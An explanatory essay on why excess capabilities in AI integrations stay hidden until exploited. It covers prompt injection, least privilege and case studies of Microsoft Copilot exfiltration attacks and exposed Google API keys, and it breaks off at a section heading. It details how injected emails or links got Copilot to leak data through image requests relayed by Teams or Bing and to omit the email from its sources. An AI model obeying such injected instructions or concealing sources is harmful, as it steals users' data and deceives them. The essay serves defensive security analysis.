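# Why dangerous capabilities of deployed AI integrations stay undiscovered until exploited

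## What an AI integration can do and why ordinary use does not show it

An AI integration is an artificial intelligence model connected to data, credentials or tools so that it can read or act in other systems. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece (a token) after another. On its own, it can only return text. Once a company connects it to a mailbox, a document store or a code repository, its text can set off actions there. When the surrounding software recognises a request to use a tool, it carries out the request and returns the result to the model. People usually call the integration an agent when the model chooses a series of these steps itself. Many integrations connect models to tools and data sources through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*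 (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through this standard.

An integration can often do more than its owner intended or knows. These extra capabilities may go unused for a long time and be discovered only when an attacker, a researcher or the agent itself uses them. Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The principle is hard to apply to integrations, partly because their jobs change from one request to the next, and partly because the owner cannot see from a list of permissions what the permissions allow in combination.

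### Granted, used, effective and excess capability

An AI office assistant might read an employee's email, search the company's files and display answers containing links. The employee asks it for a summary of new mail each morning and occasionally for the latest version of a budget. The assistant replies with a few sentences and a link to the document.

The assistant's granted capability is what its permissions and settings allow. It can read every message in the mailbox, open every file that the employee may open (quite possibly including a salary table that a colleague once shared too widely) and display formatted text. An administrator can look up the permission scope of the assistant's credential, which is the set of actions and data that the credential allows. The assistant's used capability is the much smaller set of things it does from day to day, such as reading the morning's messages,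 opening a dozen files and linking to internal pages.

Effective capability is everything the integration can actually bring about, including by combining tools or using credentials it comes across. The office assistant, for example, can send company data to strangers, although no administrator gave it permission to do so. A web address can carry text, so the assistant can copy a line from a confidential file into a link to an outside website. If the employee clicks the link, whoever runs the website receives the line. An image needs no click, because the program that displays the answer fetches it automatically. Any such route is an outward channel. Effective capability can also be narrower than the grant. The credential may permit deleting files while none of the connected tools has a delete function, and then the permission has no effect until somebody adds a tool that can delete files.

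Excess capability is the part of effective capability that the intended tasks do not need. The employee's summaries require access to mail, and the budget requests require a file search and internal links. Neither requires the salary table or external links containing text from company files. Excess capability therefore depends on the integration's purpose, and nobody can determine it unless that purpose is written down.

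Parkinson and colleagues formally define an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operation–resource pairs it can cause the system to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools, and therefore two operation–resource pairs. If each tool is counted once per repository, a user with fifty repositories has given the assistant about 2,000 pairs.

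Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this tempts developers to expose broad sets of tools and credentials from the start. A narrow token would be enough for the GitHub summary, but the user may next ask the agent to repair a failing build, which means writing code. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes how access can also widen gradually. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, grants more access than intended and moves on. Asking the user's permission at each step is a weak check. Parkinson and colleagues report that one coding agent vendor found users approved 93% of permission prompts.

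The same paper collects figures from older kinds of computing, not AI integrations. One vendor's analysis of cloud services, published in 2023, found that accounts and other identities used 1% of their permissions. A 2022 study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures compare permissions with use or need one at a time and leave out what several permissions make possible together, so they probably understate the problem for a program that combines tools freely.

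### How an outsider comes to use the surplus

Sometimes an agent uses excess capability with no outsider involved. The better-studied route is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as an email or web page. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system may follow that instruction even though the candidate has no access to the system.

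The attack may work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains it by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be reliably prevented. Parameterised queries keep the typed text separate from the command, so the database engine never executes it. A language model has no such separation to enforce, only the text so far and the next token. Developers can make the attack harder by marking outside text as data or training a model to give priority to their own instructions, but David C thinks it may never be fully preventable. Gavish (2026), in *Google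 Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone, and adds that an attack may need no input from the user.

Anyone who can email the employee can therefore put instructions in front of the office assistant's model. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

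The underlying fault is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory, so that it could collect usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

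A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's own and the added licence, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first let programs declare which authority they were using for a given request. Hardy came to prefer a more thorough fix, in which the program receives a single token that both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so that a file name alone gives no authority. In the office assistant, the employee's access rights correspond to the licence and the stranger's email to the file name. But both fixes assume a program that handles requests from different people separately, which a language model does not do. David C therefore calls the models "inherently confusable" and recommends planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access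 to the integration's tools. An owner can estimate effective capability this way without running any attacks.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" identifies integrations that an attacker could use to steal data: those that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker has no way to instruct the integration, and without an outward channel the data cannot leave. The office assistant has all three. Its mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds both confidential messages and whatever strangers send.

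Parkinson and colleagues point out that the trifecta comes from an agent's combination of capabilities, so no single tool call shows it. Withdrawing access to a private file after an agent has read it gives little protection, because the contents stay in the agent's working context. A stranger's email that arrives later in the same session can still reach them.

The test does not cover agents that can do serious harm without an outward channel, such as one that can delete a database. This is presumably why Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" guideline counts the power to change things alongside the power to send things out. The trifecta has described data theft well, however. Willison lists fourteen cases in commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. That repair leaves the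 other two ingredients in place and does not protect users who combine tools themselves.

### Why ordinary use gives no sign

Ordinary use means sessions in which nobody is trying to make the integration misbehave. In adversarial probing, attackers or testers try to make it do what it should not. A year of ordinary use without trouble is weaker evidence that an assistant is safe than it seems, for four reasons.

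First, users do not supply the inputs that trigger the capability. No employee asks for the salary table in the form of a web address, and content carrying a stranger's instructions is rare. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. This is an undercount, because a phrase search misses unusual wordings. About 70% of the instructions in the full collection were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, so human readers would not see them.

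A model that opens such a page must also act on the injected instruction for the attack to work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied at most 8% of the time, a rate seen in smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to around 1% or less. At the 8% rate, an assistant that opened 1,000 randomly chosen archive pages a day would meet an injected instruction about once in four months and act on one about once in four years. The result might be merely odd, because the most common instruction in the collection was to return random numbers.

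People don't browse at random, and attackers can target a particular person by email. Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and found that most matches were educational texts about prompt injection. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the actual injections were experiments or pranks, but the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

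If a trigger does arrive and the model follows it, the task still succeeds, so no error appears. The employee who asked for a summary gets one, and the injected instruction only adds a step. Tymshare's compiler likewise delivered the debugging output where the user had asked, and the damage was in a file that had nothing to do with compiling. A milder version happens without an attacker. In a study of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. A user who sees only the finished work has no reason to ask which tool the agent used.

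An administrator who reads the logs is only slightly better placed than the user, because the harmful action is authorised. The assistant opened a file it had permission to open and displayed a link, as it does hundreds of times a day. Microsoft warns of incidents in which the logs record which tool an agent called, but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it fell within the intended scope. Better logs would help, and David C recommends recording the model's full input and output along with every tool call, and watching for failed calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. However, an attacker who rehearses on their own account will produce those failures outside the administrator's logs.

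The capability may also arise from combining parts with different owners. One team runs the mail system, another the file search, and a third, perhaps at another company, wrote the software that displays links and images. Each can examine its own part and correctly find nothing alarming. Microsoft similarly notes that when an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each connection may look low-risk while the combination permits actions that no one authorised as a whole. Willison complains that MCP makes such combinations easy by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. No vendor sees the resulting set. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the concern to companies with several agents, whose separate permissions may combine across departments and security domains.

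Divided ownership also lets a part become dangerous without changing. Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To find the problem then, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and the person who grants a licence has no particular reason to do that.

### What a clean record proves

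A long run without incidents is still worth something, and statistics can say how much. Suppose that each session has the same small probability *p* of producing a harmful event, and that sessions are independent. The probability of *n* clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with such a run, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

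(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* independent sessions without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good when *n* exceeds 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

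If an integration has had 100,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/100,000, or 0.003%. In a popular product with 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 events a day. The true number may well be zero, but the record doesn't rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one event a day would require 30 million clean sessions, which is three full days of the product's traffic and far more than most pre-release tests could supply.

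The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any event. A guide for medical researchers, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thorough detection was before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If the owner's monitoring catches a fraction *d* of the events, a clean record limits the rate of *detected* events, *p* × *d*, to 3/*n*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). If it catches one event in ten, the 300 a day become 3,000. For an integration whose harmful actions raise no error and look normal in the logs, *d* may be close to zero, and a clean record then puts almost no limit on *p*.

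Part of the difficulty is scale, and testers can do better than count the harmful answers they see. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer actually received was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small test can support a forecast about a large deployment. When the paper extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes, however, that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the paper acknowledges that a shift in the inputs is a separate problem.

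An attacker causes this kind of shift. Let *q* be the share of ordinary sessions that contain a certain trigger, and *s* the probability that the integration acts on the trigger when it appears. In ordinary use, the integration acts on the trigger at a rate of *q* × *s* per session, and after *n* clean sessions we can infer that this rate is at most about 3/*n*. The attacker cares only about *s*, for which the bound is 3/(*nq*). When *q* is smaller than 3/*n*, this bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't restrict *s*. 100,000 clean sessions therefore set no limit on how reliably an integration acts on a trigger that appears in fewer than 3 sessions per 100,000.

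The web figures show that this case is realistic. If each session opened one random page from the archive, injected instructions would turn up in about 0.8 sessions per 100,000. An integration that followed every one of them would still have a 45% chance of encountering none in 100,000 sessions and so keeping a clean record. Once the attacker sends the email, *q* becomes 1 for that session, and the year of quiet operation does not affect what happens next. The attacker can also reword the message and try again.

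### Unknown to whom

Calling a capability undiscovered can also mean that nobody knows about it. Hardy's account suggests that this was true at Tymshare from the day the compiler received its licence until the day a user first typed the name of the billing file. Different people knew the relevant facts, but no one had put them together. Only some kind of search, by a tester or an attacker, reveals such a capability.

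In other cases, someone other than the owner knows about the weakness. Researchers may have reported it in a similar product, or a criminal may have found it and kept quiet. Often the general pattern is public but the particular instance is not. When researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that does not require the victim to click on anything, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) described it as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Eighteen months later, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of attacking Copilot, under the name ReLeak. Knowing the pattern evidently does not tell an owner which routes through a particular product are still open to attack.

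Finally, the owner may know about the capability and think it harmless. An administrator may know that the assistant displays images and regard this as a matter of layout. Willison describes a similar misjudgement, common among developers, of confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something forbidden. These developers conclude that an embarrassing answer is the model vendor's problem and think no more about it. Such owners already have the relevant facts, so more information about permissions would not help them much. They would need to see someone use an image to send data out, or work out for themselves what a stranger could do with it.

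## Microsoft 365 Copilot: company data sent out by way of an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It drafts documents, summarises mail and answers questions about a company's own files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal private data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April and finished in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June.

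Aim named the attack EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's page tracking the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also shows a rating of 7.5, which is based on a high loss of confidentiality but no ability for the attacker to alter or disable anything. Even the lower rating describes an easy attack over a network that requires no login or action by the victim.

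### How a stranger's email met the private files

Copilot's model was not trained on the company's files, so the surrounding software looks them up for each question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account of the process. When an employee asks a question, the software searches Microsoft Graph, the service that links a company's Microsoft data, for relevant items in the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The search covers only what the employee has permission to open. The software then adds what it finds to the model's context along with the question, and the model writes an answer from all of it.

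Outsiders can't query Copilot directly, but they can send email to a mailbox it searches. If a stranger's email looks relevant to an employee's question, its text enters the context alongside internal documents, even if the employee never opened it. Aim called the attack "zero-click" for this reason, though the employee still has to ask Copilot an ordinary work question.

The attacker does not know what that question will be, so the email has to look relevant to many possible questions. Such search software commonly converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then returns the passages nearest to the question. A short email has a single embedding, and few questions fall near it. Ravia describes a way around this called "RAG spraying", in which the attacker sends many emails, or one long email that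 the software will split into many passages.

Aim first considered altering the spelling of each passage, thinking this would change the embedding but leave the text readable to the model. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. That was lower than the similarity between greeting card messages and the philosophy of science. But Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it settled for a long email with sections on common workplace topics. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how soon a typical employee would have set off the attack.

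Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive item there, which could come from the retrieved documents, the earlier conversation or details such as the user's name. The attacker could therefore take whatever the employee's own questions had brought into the context, but could not search the rest of the mailbox at will.

### The safeguards and why they failed

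Microsoft had expected attacks of this type, which it called cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), and used a classifier to screen incoming content for injected instructions. Aim got past the classifier by wording the email as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but office emails often ask people to gather information, and a classifier that blocked every such request would block a good deal of legitimate work.

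Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual form of a link in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, but missed a less common form that the display software accepted. This let Aim get data out if the employee clicked a link. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click.

The page's Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which it may load content, still blocked images from the attacker's server. Aim looked for a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams did not require this. The browser sent the image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker's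 server with the stolen text in the address. The policy did not block this second request because it controls only the browser's connections.

Copilot also normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email afterwards. But the injected text included an instruction to its "recipient" not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. A warning that the model can omit offers little protection against an attacker who can give the model instructions.

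Microsoft had intended every feature in this chain, and none was secret. Reading mail was one of Copilot's selling points, and both forms of Markdown link are part of the notation. Anyone could read the list of permitted domains, because a browser has to receive the list to enforce it. Ravia published 29 different entries, several of which cover every subdomain of a large service. The Teams service was designed to fetch addresses, and it became dangerous only when an outsider could make an employee's browser send it confidential text. That required a model that read private files and strangers' mail together, and a page that displayed the images in the model's output. This is another case of the lethal trifecta, with an outward channel built from parts that looked closed when Microsoft considered them separately.

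Ordinary use gave no sign of the vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image in Copilot's answer. Microsoft knew the general danger and had built defences against it, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it knew of this way around them before Aim's report. Customers did not learn of the vulnerability until about four months after that report. Telling them earlier would also have alerted attackers, and it might not have helped much, since Ravia believes that no setting available to an administrator could have prevented the attack.

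### Whether "LLM scope violation" is a new idea

Aim presented EchoLeak as the first example of an "LLM scope violation" (LLM: large language model). Ravia defines this as instructions from an untrusted input making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input was the outsider's email, and the trusted data was the internal material in the same context.

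Ravia defends the term by arguing that narrower names lead to better defences. A buffer overflow, for example, is an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Once engineers had named the variety that affects the stack, where a program keeps track of what to do next, they could design a specific protection, the "stack canary". This is a marker value placed in memory, and a change in it reveals the overflow before the program acts on it. Ravia wants AI applications to have a comparable check that operates while the model is running.

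Willison does not think the pattern is new or needs its own name, because it comes from mixing trusted and untrusted text, like any other prompt injection. Another of Ravia's comparisons somewhat supports this objection. Ravia likens the email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected resources through a "suid" program, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. This closely resembles Hardy's confused deputy, the compiler that overwrote its own company's billing records.

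The term adds little as an explanation, but it may be more useful as a specification for a detector. The hidden instruction in David C's recruitment example need not involve any data beyond the CV, whereas an email that asks for the most sensitive item in the surrounding documents refers to data outside itself. A detector that compared an instruction's source with the data it refers to would not depend on the wording that got past Microsoft's classifier. However, it would need reliable labels for the source of every passage, and Ravia gives no figures for how well such a detector works. Aim also sells a product based on the idea.

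Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter use of the same labels. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and consult outside email only when the user explicitly asks. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown senders never contributes to answers about internal projects, but their table of defences marks this measure as failing to stop the final theft. They ran no experiments to support either assessment. An assistant that ignores outside mail would also be of little use to a salesperson who wants to know what a client asked for last week.

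### No known victims

Aim knew of no affected customers, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Microsoft has said little else publicly. Its catalogue entry describes the flaw as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information. Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything because it had fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Microsoft was in a better position than its customers to look for victims. The stolen text would have passed through a Teams service, so Microsoft's logs, if kept in enough detail, might have shown requests to unfamiliar addresses with odd text attached. A customer would have seen only a broken image and an email that looked like office mail. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than a customer's clean record, but Ravia relays it without saying which logs Microsoft searched or how far back they went.

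Even a thorough search would show only that attackers had not used the route before May 2025. It would not show that the route was hard to use, and Aim's demonstration worked against the real product with its safeguards switched on. Reddy and Gujral conclude that disclosure after the repair "prevented harm". That is plausible for the period after June, when anyone could read how the attack worked, but for the months before May the only evidence is Microsoft's statement.

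### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Another security company, Varonis, reported the next two attacks, which began with a link instead of an email. Varonis' *Reprompt* concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like many AI services, Copilot Personal accepted a question in a web address and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to Microsoft's real website, and a single click would run them in the victim's session. Other researchers had already described this entry point in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

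Copilot Personal could fetch web addresses itself, which gave an attacker a way to send data out. It usually refused to fetch an address without a good reason, so Varonis invented a harmless-looking one. Copilot also removed sensitive text from an address before fetching it, but only on the first request, so the text went through when Varonis had Copilot repeat the request. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check for speed. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions based on the data it had just received, so inspecting the original link would not reveal what the attacker was after. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details from past chats, and that the attack continued after the user closed the chat.

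Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026. Varonis had reported it the previous August, according to uinat, but that site gets the disclosure date wrong, so its account deserves some caution. The patch blocked prompt injection through web addresses, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users*. Varonis said that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

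That was true of Reprompt as a complete attack, but the entry point also existed in the business product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes the same trick in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. The researchers write that they were surprised it worked there because they expected stronger protections. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and catalogued it as CVE-2026-42824. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the repair to early June, so the entry point stayed open in the business product for more than four months after Microsoft closed it in the consumer one.

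SearchLeak also had to get an image past two defences. The first was a code block, which makes a browser show formatting instructions as plain text. Microsoft put the answer inside one only after the model had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the protection took effect. The second defence, the Content Security Policy, blocked the attacker's domain but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature for searching by image. Bing's servers fetch an image when given its address, so they delivered the stolen text to the attacker, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

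Varonis considers every link in this chain necessary. The web address supplies the hostile instructions, the timing gap lets the image load, and Bing gets the request past the browser, which would otherwise block it. The timing gap and the Bing feature are familiar types of web flaw. Microsoft's engineers could have known about either and reasonably ranked it low, because it became useful to attackers only once a model would write an attacker's image into its answer.

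SearchLeak gave an attacker more control than EchoLeak because the attacker wrote the search, whereas EchoLeak depended on what the employee happened to ask. Copilot ran the search with all of the victim's permissions, so Varonis counts salary files, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the data at risk. The demonstration took only the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code. The risk to the other data is inferred from what Enterprise Search can read.

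### What the repairs left in place

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, another Varonis attack. It combined malicious links with memory poisoning, which plants instructions in the information an assistant keeps between conversations. Microsoft fixed this vulnerability on its servers too.

On 3 December the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new zero-click attacks against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacks were research, and Cato knows of no criminal use, although Fadilpašić's headline attributes them to "hackers" and a "campaign". They again start with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while handling a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft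 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or program code, and Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

| Attack | Product | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email retrieved by Copilot | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Question inside a web link | Copilot's own web requests | January 2026 |
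| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Question inside a web link | Image request relayed by Bing | June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email retrieved by Copilot | Image request relayed by Bing, saved file link, or code | September to November 2026 |

Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in June 2025, a year before SearchLeak used it. EchoLeak had shown that a permitted service which fetches outside addresses can carry data out, so anyone could have checked the 29 entries for other such services. Varonis now recommends that review. NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026) describes one of the December attacks as sending data through Bing again. Since Microsoft did not repair any of the three until September, its June fix for SearchLeak apparently either broke that chain at a step other than Bing or closed one route through Bing and missed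 another.

The code route had a different flaw. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, had a documented block on outgoing traffic, but the block failed. A careful customer who read the documentation would have concluded that traffic could not leave the sandbox, and only a test could have shown that it could.

Each time, Microsoft removed a way for an attacker's content to get in or for data to get out. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of a new option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. None of the published fixes reduced what Copilot can read by default. In June 2026 it still searched with the employee's full permissions, and in the autumn a stranger's email could still enter the same context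 as internal mail.

There is a reasonable case for shutting the outward channels, since this keeps the access to mail and files that customers pay for, and data cannot leave if every channel is shut. Reddy and Gujral's table rates strict limits on outgoing requests above attempts to separate trusted from untrusted text. But nobody seems to have a complete list of the channels. Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

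Cato sells protection against such attacks. The run of discoveries doesn't prove that Copilot is getting worse, because it is a popular target and researchers who have broken it once know where to look next. But all the attacks described here came from two teams, Aim's (later Cato's) and Varonis's. It is unknown how many routes remain or how many other people have been looking for them.

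## Google API keys that gained access to Gemini after they were published

The Google API keys were harmless when developers published them, so a careful review at that time would rightly have passed them. They became dangerous later, when they began to give access to Google's Gemini models. With EchoLeak, by contrast, everything an attacker needed was already in Copilot when Aim began looking, so a sufficiently imaginative reviewer could have found the route first.

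An API (application programming interface) lets one program request a service from another. When a web page shows a Google map, the visitor's browser requests it from the Maps API and sends an API key, a string of characters beginning with "AIza". Google uses the key to determine which project to bill. Google Cloud customers use projects to group their services, keys and payments. According to Google's documentation, a standard key does not identify the caller, so it was closer to an account number than to a password.

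A Maps key has to be in the web page, where anyone can read it, because the browser needs to send it to Google. Google therefore told developers to paste the key into their HTML. It gave similar advice for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, where the key only identifies the project and separate security rules protect the data. PPC Land quotes Firebase's security checklist as saying of API keys that developers "can safely embed them in client code", which is code that runs on the user's device. This advice was sound as long as the worst a stranger could do with a key was use up somebody's Maps allowance.

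### How an old key opens a new service

Google used the same type of key for Gemini. A program with a valid key can query a model at the project owner's expense. Owners can also store documents with the Gemini API for the models to process, which makes the project an AI integration and the key its credential.

In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security published Joe Leon's study *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, which describes how a public key can gain access to Gemini. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it on a public page. Later, perhaps years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea. The map key then works for Gemini too, and Google neither warns the key's owner nor asks anyone to confirm the change.

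The keys gained access because Google created them as "unrestricted" by default. An unrestricted key can call any service that is enabled in its project at the time of the request, so anyone who enables a service such as Gemini gives every unrestricted key in the project access to it. A key restricted to Maps stays restricted to Maps, so PPC Land overstates the problem when it writes that every existing key gains access to Gemini.

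The colleague may have enabled the Gemini API unintentionally. Google's documentation lists permission to enable it among those needed to create a key in AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers. Someone who sensibly created a new, private key for an experiment could therefore have given the old public keys access to Gemini.

According to Leon, a stranger who copied such a key could reach stored files and cached text, run up thousands of dollars in charges a day, or exhaust the project's quota so that its own Gemini services stopped. However, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a note from August that nobody can download uploaded files. A stranger might still be able to have a model read a file and report its contents.

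The owner saw no sign of this in ordinary use, because the map kept loading and the page and key looked the same. Yankulin's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* explains that Google Cloud can count requests by key and by service. An owner who checked could therefore see Gemini requests made with a map key, but only after somebody had made them.

### Scanning from outside

Truffle makes TruffleHog, a tool that searches for leaked credentials, so it benefits from attention to the subject. Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used. That edition contained about 700 tebibytes from 2.29 billion pages. Google's keys share a recognisable format, so a text search can find them.

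A key's format does not show which services it works with, so Leon had to test each key. According to Willison (2026), the test was a request for Gemini's list of available models. The request succeeded for 2,863 keys, which showed that those keys could access Gemini. The test never read the owners' files, so it did not show how many projects had stored anything worth stealing.

The working keys belonged to financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google, among others. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon established the date from the Internet Archive and found no attempt to use AI on the page.

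The total could be too low or too high. Common Crawl holds only part of the web, and the scan missed any project that enabled Gemini afterwards. But the test also can't distinguish a map key that gained access from a key that someone made for Gemini and carelessly published. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) describes how Gemini keys get published in apps built with AI tools, where the quickest way to add an AI feature is to call Gemini straight from the page. Leon says the keys were originally deployed for services such as Maps, but does not explain how Truffle established this for each key. For Google's own key, the date shows that it gained access after it was published.

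Mobile apps contain many more keys. PPC Land reports that Quokka, a mobile security company, scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000 apps. Quokka found just over 35,000 different keys, so many apps must have shared one. Some of these keys may not have access to Gemini, either because their projects never enabled it or because their owners restricted the keys. PPC Land mentions no test like Truffle's, so the 35,000 figure is best read as the number of keys that should be tested.

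Scanning from outside works unusually well for finding this kind of weakness. Truffle did not need cooperation from the thousands of key owners or knowledge of how they had set up their projects. It tested directly whether each key gave access to Gemini, regardless of what the owner believed. Repeating the scan will also reveal access gained since the last one, even if nobody announced a change.

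Scanning finds only keys that are already public, and the people scanning have to know what to test for. Testing the same keys against Maps alone would have shown nothing unusual. The people scanning also don't know what a key's owner intended, and may have trouble identifying the owner. Truffle gave its list to Google, which could restrict the keys itself. An attacker could have searched the same archive without telling anyone.

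### From "intended" behaviour to a repair

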